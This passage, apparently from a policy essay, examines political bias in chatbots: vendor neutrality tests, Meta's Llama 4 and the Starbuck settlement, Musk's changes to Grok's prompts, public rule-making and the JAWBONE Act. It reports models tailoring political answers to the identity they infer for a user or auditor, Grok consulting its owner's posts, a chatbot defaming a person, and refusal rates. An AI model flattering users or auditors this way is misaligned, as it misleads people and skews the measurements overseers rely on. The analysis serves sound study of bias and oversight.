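Both companies used their own models as graders, which invites suspicion. To check its results, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and it agreed with Claude on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. The two models could still be making the same mistakes, so their agreement does not show that the grades are right. They also applied different standards of fairness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, or when one side got a visibly weaker argument, while Claude gave those pairs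 lower scores.

Newer models have not all scored higher on Anthropic's test. When Phan and colleagues ran it in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 90, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82 and Grok 4.3 scored 53. Grok 4 had scored 96 percent, but Anthropic tested it with its system prompt, and a difference in setup could explain part of the drop.

A developer can look good or bad depending on which test it chooses. OpenAI found more bias in o3 than in GPT-4o, at least in the worst cases. On Phan and colleagues' measures, o3 did much better than GPT-4o, mostly because it more often made the case a user had asked for.

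### Equal space for unequal evidence

Suppose Marsh says that a chemical used to treat drinking water causes kidney disease. Of twenty good studies on the question, nineteen found no harm and one found some. A developer measures its chatbot's neutrality by counting the words it gives to each side. If one side gets *a* words and the other gets *b*, the score is 100 × (1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)). An answer that gives both sides equal space scores 100, and an answer that covers only one side scores 0.

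| Words on the evidence of no harm | Words on the evidence of harm | Neutrality score | Gap between the share of words and the share of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 10 | 10 | 0 points |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 20 points |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 45 points |

The chatbot scores highest when its answer misrepresents the evidence most. A careful answer would weigh the quality of these 20 studies rather than just count them, but no reasonable weighting would produce a tie. A developer that trained its model to raise this score would be teaching it to mislead people about their water.

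Both companies' tests are less crude than this. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so the grader has to decide whether Marsh's is one of them. Anthropic's measure is more exposed to the problem. If two users asked for essays, one arguing that the chemical is safe and the other that it is harmful, an honest model might write a strong essay and a hesitant one. It would lose points for the difference, but could regain them by making the hesitant essay more convincing. Anthropic does tell Claude to be accurate on every subject, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy.

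One solution is to set a different target for each question before testing begins. Timoneda used a scale from 0 to 10 and expected answers on abortion to fall between 4 and 6. The target on climate change was 10, the position that warming is serious and caused by humans. This approach gives power to whoever decides which questions are settled or contested. Marsh could persuade the developer to move the water chemical from the settled list to the contested one instead of attacking the test.

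### Llama 4 and a critic who became an adviser

Meta announced its own move toward balance in April 2025, when it released Llama 4. It wrote that all leading language models had "historically" leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides. It gave three results:

- Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of prompts on debated topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3.
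- Fewer than 1 percent of its responses showed unequal refusals.
- It showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok and half as often as Llama 3.3.

Meta did not specify which kind of political leaning it had reduced, as interest.co.nz observed. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) added that an earlier Llama model had given the most right-wing authoritarian answers of any model tested in a 2023 study by university researchers. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* objected that Meta had focused on left-leaning answers, while years of research had found discrimination by race, gender and nationality.

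The gay rights organization GLAAD told Axios that some of Llama 4's answers already mentioned conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change a person's sexual orientation. GLAAD called this "both-sidesism". It did not publish a count, and mentioning a practice is different from endorsing it. But this is the mistake one would expect from a model trained to give two sides to a question that medical organizations consider settled.

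Llama 4 did much worse in Anthropic's later test, with the lowest score for even-handedness of the six models and the highest refusal rate, 9 percent. Meta's figures could still be correct, because the two companies used different prompts. Anthropic asked for partisan essays, stories and jokes, which a model may refuse more often than a question about policy. The two graders also disagreed more about Llama 4 than about any other model.

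In the month Meta released Llama 4, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued the company for defamation. Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, said Meta's chatbot had repeatedly and falsely told people he took part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. It also said he had denied the Holocaust and pleaded guilty to a crime, Fortune reported. Starbuck said Meta then "blacklisted" his name, but that this didn't solve the problem because his name still came up in news stories and users could ask the chatbot for more. Blocking a name is the quickest remedy for a complaint about one person, but it doesn't change what the model learned.

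Starbuck and Meta settled later in 2025. Duffy reported in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Starbuck issued a joint statement with Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer. Starbuck became a consultant to Meta's product policy team to help it reduce political bias and invented facts. According to the statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, Meta had made "tremendous strides" on both since it began talking to him. The statement contains no measurements of that progress.

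The lawsuit was about factual errors. Anyone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal deserves a correction, whatever their politics, and may have useful advice about preventing similar mistakes. But the settlement also gave Starbuck, an interested party, a voice on ideological bias, a contested subject that went beyond his complaint about accuracy. Meta would have a better defense if it had given a critic from the left a similar role.

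Meta had finished Llama 4 before the settlement, so his advice cannot explain that model's behavior. Meta has not published a comparison that would show whether his advice changed later models.

### Musk's complaints and Grok's instructions

At xAI, the complaints came from the owner, Elon Musk. He had promised a politically neutral chatbot, but he often found Grok's answers too progressive and announced on X that he would fix them. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he promised a fix by morning. Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favorite causes, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

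The New York Times tested the effect of such edits. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarizes what they found:

| Date in 2025 | Grok's instructions | Example of an answer |
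|---|---|---|
| May 16 | An earlier prompt | It could not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| July 6 | Give "politically incorrect" answers | The left had been associated with more violent incidents |
| July 11 | Be more independent and do not blindly trust mainstream media | There are only two genders, though on July 8 it had said there might be infinitely many |
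| July 15 | An earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers | None given |

Musk's involvement in the first change is well documented. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to correct it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI's July instructions also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

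FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk had changed the model's answers, but not reliably in the direction he wanted. A short instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't specify a position on abortion, so the model has to infer one.

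The test is unusually good evidence of cause and effect. The reporters replayed old prompts, so they could compare instructions without waiting for xAI to release a new model. They also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't include these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to ChatGPT's and Gemini's, so the public chatbot's slant must have come largely from the prompt.

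Musk influenced some of Grok's answers without anyone having to edit each one. According to SpaceDaily, Agence France-Presse found that Grok 4 searched Musk's posts on X before giving a one-word answer about which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It searched his posts only for certain questions. Grok told reporters it had no instructions to do this, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence either way.

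An AI company's owner can change a model's prompt overnight, while a senator or regulator first has to persuade or frighten someone at the company into changing it. An employee may also be able to change it. In May 2025, an xAI employee acting alone added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt, and Grok repeated the claim in public until the company removed the line.

### Have the answers become more neutral?

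Developers have a commercial reason to care about slant even when no official complains. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious subjects. Users trusted many of the models more after the researchers prompted them to take a neutral stance. Perceived slant is a good measure of whether answers will annoy customers, but it doesn't reliably track accuracy, since a correct answer can sound partisan when one party disputes the facts.

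Most of the models tested still leaned liberal the following spring. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played political scenarios and scored them from −100, the most conservative, to +100, the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its answers varied so much that this was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A Llama model scored 38.6, at the liberal end of the group, despite Meta's stated goal.

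To find out whether models are changing, researchers have to ask the same questions of successive releases. Phan and colleagues did so with prompts about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. For example, they asked GPT-5.5 for an attack on Christianity and got nearly 500 words, but when they asked for one on Islam it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique. They measured how evenly a model's tone treated each pair and how helpful its answers were on average (figures rounded):

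| Model | Even tone | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 87% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 51% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49% | 24% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 30% | 59% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 64% | 52% |
| Grok 3 | 30% | 79% | 54% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% | 68% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 72% | 48% |

GPT-5 clearly improved on GPT-4o, which supports OpenAI's finding. But GPT-5.2 lost nearly all of the gain, and GPT-5.5 recovered only part of it. These later results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to Fox News that bias keeps declining with newer models, unless the two tests measure different things. They partly do, because Phan and colleagues reward a model for arguing whichever side it is given.

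Claude 3 Opus had the most even tone of the ten models in the table and was by far the least helpful. A model that hedges everything treats both sides alike, so a developer that tracked only tone would have ranked Claude 3 Opus first. Phan and colleagues call their helpfulness measure a consistency score, but it averages the answers without comparing the two sides. A model could score 50 percent by helping everyone halfway or by helping one side fully and the other not at all.

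These tests also use single prompts, and chatbots adapt to the person they are talking to. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three standard political questionnaires and changed only the stated identity of the person asking. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that such tests partly measure how a model tailors its answers to suit the person it infers is testing it. A new model might therefore score as less biased only because it infers a different identity for that person.

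Timoneda tested this in longer conversations. In 7,500 scripted chats with six systems, a user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Gemma, an open model from Google, refused every time. All six systems adapted to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so their developers had chosen their restraint on abortion or trained it into them, deliberately or not.

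OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want neutrality, yet each company's model treated the two sides differently. Neither company's 2025 test would have detected this, because both evaluate only single replies to users with no history. However, Timoneda tested the models through the developers' business interfaces, where Anthropic's consumer instructions on even-handedness do not apply, so the public version of Claude might behave differently.

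Timoneda also compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3. Grok's average position stayed flat, so a single bias score would have shown no change, but Grok 4.3 had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion while still accommodating conservative ones.

### Changes that followed pressure and changes it caused

Models also change without any known complaint. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all, to measure how language models judge startups seeking investment. One model's pattern of bias was significantly different a year later, although the developer still sold it under the same name. A researcher who saw such a shift in political answers could mistake it for a response to political pressure, such as a letter from Congress. The cause is even harder to identify if nobody tested the model beforehand. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study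 of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked a fixed set of questions throughout the campaign because researchers cannot go back and record a model's earlier answers.

Showing that pressure changed a model's behavior requires evidence that someone demanded a change, that the developer made one because of the demand, and that the model's answers changed as a result. Few of the cases have evidence for all three.

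| Change | Evidence that pressure caused it | Evidence that answers moved |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompts, July 2025 | Strong, because Musk announced the fixes | Strong, from the replayed prompts |
| Starbuck's role at Meta | Strong, because it was part of a settlement | None published |
| Llama 4's political training | Circumstantial | Meta's own figures, which Anthropic's test partly contradicts |
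| OpenAI's bias test | Timing | GPT-5 improved, but later models did not improve steadily |
| Anthropic's bias test | Timing | No steady trend |

For Llama 4, the circumstantial evidence is Meta's wording, which repeated a common conservative complaint. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Axios that it was "a pretty blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favor. That may be right, but Hanna was interpreting a public statement and did not claim to know what happened inside Meta.

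The timing of the OpenAI and Anthropic tests also suggests that they may have been partly a response to political pressure. Both companies published their tests within four months of Trump's July 2025 order that federal agencies buy only ideologically neutral models. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". A company that wanted to keep federal customers had a reason to publish such results.

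But the order cannot have started the work at either company. Anthropic had trained Claude on its political traits since early 2024 and had reported bias assessments with each new model since February 2025. OpenAI said its test took months of work, and it released GPT-5 about two weeks after the order, too late for the order to have shaped most of the training. The companies may have been responding to older complaints from conservatives, to customers who disliked being lectured, or to their own view of what a good chatbot should do. The order more plausibly influenced when they published their tests and how prominently they advertised the scores.

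## Who should decide, and how pressure could be made visible

Whether Meta should have taken advice from Robby Starbuck on ideological bias depends on who ought to set a chatbot's values. The usual candidates are its developer, elected officials, the individual user and a representative sample of the public.

### Four candidates

The argument for letting developers decide is that a model specification is like an editorial policy. Somebody has to choose which answers to reward, and a company that makes those choices openly and competes for users is doing what newspapers have long done. If one chatbot declines to rank politicians and another ranks them freely, people can use whichever they prefer, and no official has to rule on which is right. But newspaper readers generally know whose opinions they are getting and can easily buy another paper. Only a few companies make the leading AI models,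 other businesses build those models into their own products, and few users have read the rules the models are trained to follow. A developer's decision can also rest with one person, as it did with Elon Musk at xAI.

One argument for letting elected governments decide is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. This argument is most convincing when a legislature passes a general law after an open debate, as Germany did with Holocaust denial. It is much less convincing when one official sends a letter, because officials are among the people chatbots evaluate. Andrew Bailey, for example, objected to how chatbots ranked a president of his own party. An official who can change what voters read about the government's record also weakens the elections that give officials their authority.

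Personal settings could end many disputes without either side winning. Marsh's supporters could ask for a sympathetic account of the vote on the police files, and opponents could ask for a critical one. The main objection is that answers affect other people too. Marsh has an interest in not being falsely called a criminal, whatever the user wants to read, and no setting should change how a chatbot reports 20 studies of a water chemical. Someone also has to choose the default, which is the only setting most people will ever see. And Timoneda found that some models already shift toward the politics a user reveals in small talk, which is closer to flattering users than to letting them choose.

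The last option is to let a group of ordinary people, selected to resemble the population, decide. They don't have to fund a campaign or please a regulator, and they can hear arguments before they decide. Lobbyists would struggle to reach them because nobody knows in advance who they will be. However, the group answers only the questions it is given, and the organizer picks the country, writes the opening questions, turns the votes into rules and can ignore the result.

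These four do not have to compete over every answer. Evidence should settle whether Marsh paid a fine, users can choose the slant of an argument they request, and legislatures can outlaw some answers. The hardest remaining choice is the default for users who don't choose, and a sample of the public has the most to offer there.

### A thousand Americans write a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

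Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers looked for statements that both groups supported, scoring each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 30 percent in the other would score 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3), while one with 60 percent in both would score 0.36. If the groups were the same size, the two statements would have equal support overall, but the second would rank higher because its support was even across the groups.

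About half of the ideas in the public's rules matched those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each set of rules. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and math and had similar political leanings. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

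The experiment showed that a developer can train a working model on rules from the public, but not that the public can settle political disputes. The researchers left out statements that divided the groups, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. A procedure that keeps only points of agreement gives developers little guidance on the questions that interested parties fight over.

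In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle on disability rights from the exercise to Claude's constitution. It did not give the public a binding vote, and its own staff led the writing of the 2026 constitution. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on its Model Spec in 2025 and adopted some changes, but it also kept the final decision.

### Why interested parties are heard first

Suppose Marsh's campaign would pay $200,000 to have a chatbot stop mentioning the ethics fine. Two million voters would lose a fact worth 25 cents to each of them, or $500,000 in all. The change would do more harm than good, but the campaign would hire a lawyer to get it, while no voter would lose enough to bother writing a letter. Most wouldn't know the fact was missing. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have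 a little at stake.

Newsmax's campaign over the Omnicom merger fits this pattern. Companies have little reason to correct the imbalance. *Jawboning Little Tech*, a post by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, argues that companies may not resist officials even when censorship greatly harms users. It adds that startups are the least able to refuse because they lack the money for a long lawsuit and political connections in Washington. The firm has an interest in protecting startups, but Anthropic's months in two courts suggest that it is right about how expensive a lawsuit can be.

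According to Platformer, politicians' complaints led Meta to decide to stop fact-checking political speech. Platformer also noted in 2025 that no leader of an AI lab had publicly defended the right to free expression after Missouri's letters.

Users speak up when someone tells them what is about to change. Members of the public could object to Gmail's pilot because the FEC had to publish Google's request before ruling on it. The commissioners ruled against the objectors, but had to consider their objections. Google held no such public consultation on its 2026 program.

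Americans are uneasy about this kind of pressure, at least in general. *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* (Calvert, 2026) reports an April 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. Seventy-seven percent were at least somewhat concerned about the federal government pressuring technology companies for unrestricted access to their products for mass surveillance, and 75 percent were at least somewhat concerned about it pressuring social media companies to suppress certain viewpoints. Fifty-eight percent had little or no confidence that Trump would protect their First Amendment rights.

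These figures probably overstate how strongly people feel, because they include people who were only "somewhat" concerned. The questions also named purposes that few people would defend, and more people might accept an official asking a company to correct a false voting date. Calvert mentions no question about chatbots' answers, so the poll is only indirect evidence of what Americans think about pressure to change those answers.

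Interested parties often notice real errors first, which is a good reply to the complaint that they get too much attention. Election officials caught Grok's false ballot deadlines, and Starbuck found that Meta's chatbot was accusing him of crimes. They had more reason to check than anyone else. A developer that ignored every complaint from a politician would leave many mistakes uncorrected.

The developer can use such a complaint as evidence without giving the complainant any say over its values. If the chatbot has confused Marsh with another official of the same name, the developer should correct the answer and test the chatbot on a few hundred other officials who share a name with someone. The wider test would also help people who have no lawyer and never complained.

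### What developers report now

Developers publish regular counts of government requests, but the counts cover requests for information about users. These are the latest figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, along with earlier reports from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Type of request | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
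| Users' prompts and the model's answers | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Account details, such as names | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 | 0 |
| Changes to how the model answers | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI's total more than doubled in six months, from 309 to 794. These reports show how often police sought users' conversations, but not whether any official wanted more favorable answers about a senator. Anthropic (2026) also reports on its own enforcement, stating that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal.

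OpenAI (2026) requires officials who want content removed to write from a government email address, explain the legal basis and identify the content. It then considers its own rules, the law and the effect on users' human rights. It may notify users but does not promise to. This procedure suits an order to remove a particular item, but it is a poor fit for a phone call about how ChatGPT describes a senator, because the caller may cite no law and the complaint concerns answers ChatGPT has not yet written.

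### What a log of requests would add

Google has shown that a company can keep a much more detailed log. Its *Government requests to remove content* report counts requests from courts and agencies every six months. Maynard's *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* describes the underlying data, which cover 160 countries and 42 products from 2019 to mid-2025. For each item, the data show the kind of body that made the request, the product it named, the reason for the request and Google's response. "Government criticism" is one of 22 possible reasons.

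This log lists items such as web pages, videos and accounts. A log for chatbots would need different columns, such as the subject of the answers, the change the official wanted and the part of the system the developer altered. In the Modi case, the public already knew what the Indian minister had complained about, but could have learned from such a log whether Google responded with a filter for Indian users or a change that affected everyone.

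The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests at every stage, from training to deployment. It also wants them to tell users when a law, a company policy or informal pressure has influenced an answer. Since 2024, Meta has told social media users when it removes their posts because of a government request. A chatbot developer could do the same when a filter blocks an answer, but it would struggle to do so for a change made in training, because nobody could say which later answers the change had affected.

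A company's log is also reliable only if the company is honest. Governments are unlikely to fill the gaps voluntarily, judging by Asare-Kyei's account of the Board's fruitless requests for records.

### Dated rules and outside audits

The America First Policy Institute, which sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic, thinks policymakers should require developers to publish their system specifications and test results. Customers and courts could then judge a model "without government dictating AI values". Publication would be more useful if developers kept every old version and dated each change.

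Dated instructions let reporters trace the changes in Grok's answers, and they would probably have explained America.gov's sudden refusals too. But a dated rule shows what changed and when, not who asked for it. If OpenAI added a sentence about ranking politicians to its Model Spec after a senator's call, readers would see the sentence but wouldn't know about the call. Developers could fix this by noting beside each change whether an official or other interested party requested it.

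Published rules also leave out much of what determines a model's answers, including the sample answers used in training and the relative weights of the reward signals. An auditor with access to internal records could examine these. With the same access, an auditor could have determined whether Gmail and Facebook applied different rules to the left and the right.

Audits also have weaknesses. An auditor who arrives after a change needs the earlier model for comparison, so developers would have to keep old versions. A developer that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Officials can also put pressure on auditors, as the FTC did with NewsGuard, itself a kind of auditor. An audit would be better at finding unequal treatment than its cause, unless the auditor could read the company's correspondence with officials.

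### The JAWBONE Act

In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act*, which would require the government to disclose much of that correspondence. Its supporters include FIRE, the ACLU and Americans for Tax Reform, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights Against Government*.

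First, it would forbid federal agencies and employees to coerce broadcasters, online services and AI providers into changing lawful expression. Coercion would include taking, threatening or implying any "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action". Judges would consider eight factors, including whether the message was private, whether it carried a disclaimer that it had no legal force, and whether the company went against its own policies. For AI systems, the ban would cover pressure to add information as well as to remove or alter it. That would fill the gap Lakier found in the case law, since a federal official could no longer threaten a developer to make its system praise Senator Marsh more.

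Anyone harmed could sue for damages, even if the company had refused to give in. This would ease the problem of proof that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. When the government asked a judge to dismiss a case, the judge could give the plaintiff 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to obtain evidence. In the earlier example of 80 removed posts, that might be enough time to identify the 20 that were removed because of officials. But the judge could refuse, and Congress cannot abolish the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show an injury.

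A court can sometimes act without a new law. In *Rosado v. Bondi*, a federal judge found in April 2026 that two former Trump administration officials had probably coerced Facebook into removing a group about immigration enforcement and Apple into dropping a related app, according to Calvert. The judge then barred the government from continuing the pressure. The plaintiffs knew exactly what they had lost because the dispute concerned a specific group and app, but a chatbot's users would rarely know what such pressure had taken from them.

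Second, the bill would create a public, searchable website of federal officials' communications with these companies about expression, including the companies' policies on it. Agencies would report at least every 120 days, and inspectors general would check their compliance every two years. The website would summarize each message and identify any request in it, even an implied one. A company could also use the site to file a complaint. The log would miss a lot, as the cases show:

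| Case | Would it appear in the log? |
|---|---|
| The FTC chairman's letter to Apple about its news app | Probably, unless it counted as part of a lawful investigation |
| The FTC's demand for NewsGuard's files | Probably not, because lawful investigations are exempt |
| Google's promise to stop using an outside blocklist | No, because the log covers messages from officials, not replies |
| Missouri's letters about ranking presidents | No, because the bill covers only federal officials |
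| Any order to change America.gov's answers | Probably not, because agencies' directions about their own use of a system are exempt |
| Starbuck's advice to Meta | No, because he is a private citizen |

The exemption for investigations is the most worrying gap, because it gives an official a reason to open an investigation instead of writing a letter. The exemption applies only if the action does not violate the First Amendment, and in a lawsuit the government would have to prove that it applied. But agencies would initially decide what to leave out of the log, and an inspector general might not review the decision for two years. The text also doesn't mention members of Congress, so a senator's private call to a developer might never be logged.

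The committee approved an amended version by 18 votes to 10 on September 16, with three Democrats joining the Republicans (Roll Call, *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, supports a remedy for people whose speech the government suppresses. She said the bill would have let Jimmy Kimmel sue over the pressure to take his show off the air (Shepardson, *US Senate panel approves bill to bar government officials from pressuring networks*, 2026). But she thinks the bill goes too far on AI. She argued that an Energy Department employee could be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, because no federal law on AI would make the request part of lawful enforcement.

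Cantwell's example is weaker than it sounds, since the June text forbids coercion and a plain request is not coercion. But the definition is broad enough that a nervous employee at an agency with power over the company might say nothing. The amended version makes her concern more serious because it exempts only the enforcement of federal law, while the original also exempted enforcement of state law. The committee voted 15 to 13 to reject her amendment, which would have removed AI providers and the public log from the bill. Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to keep working with her on how the bill applies to AI.

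The bill still has to pass the full Senate and the House, and neither appears to have voted on it as of early December 2026. If they don't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it became law, the government's standards agency would have a year to write the logging rules, so the public might wait well over a year to read the first entry.
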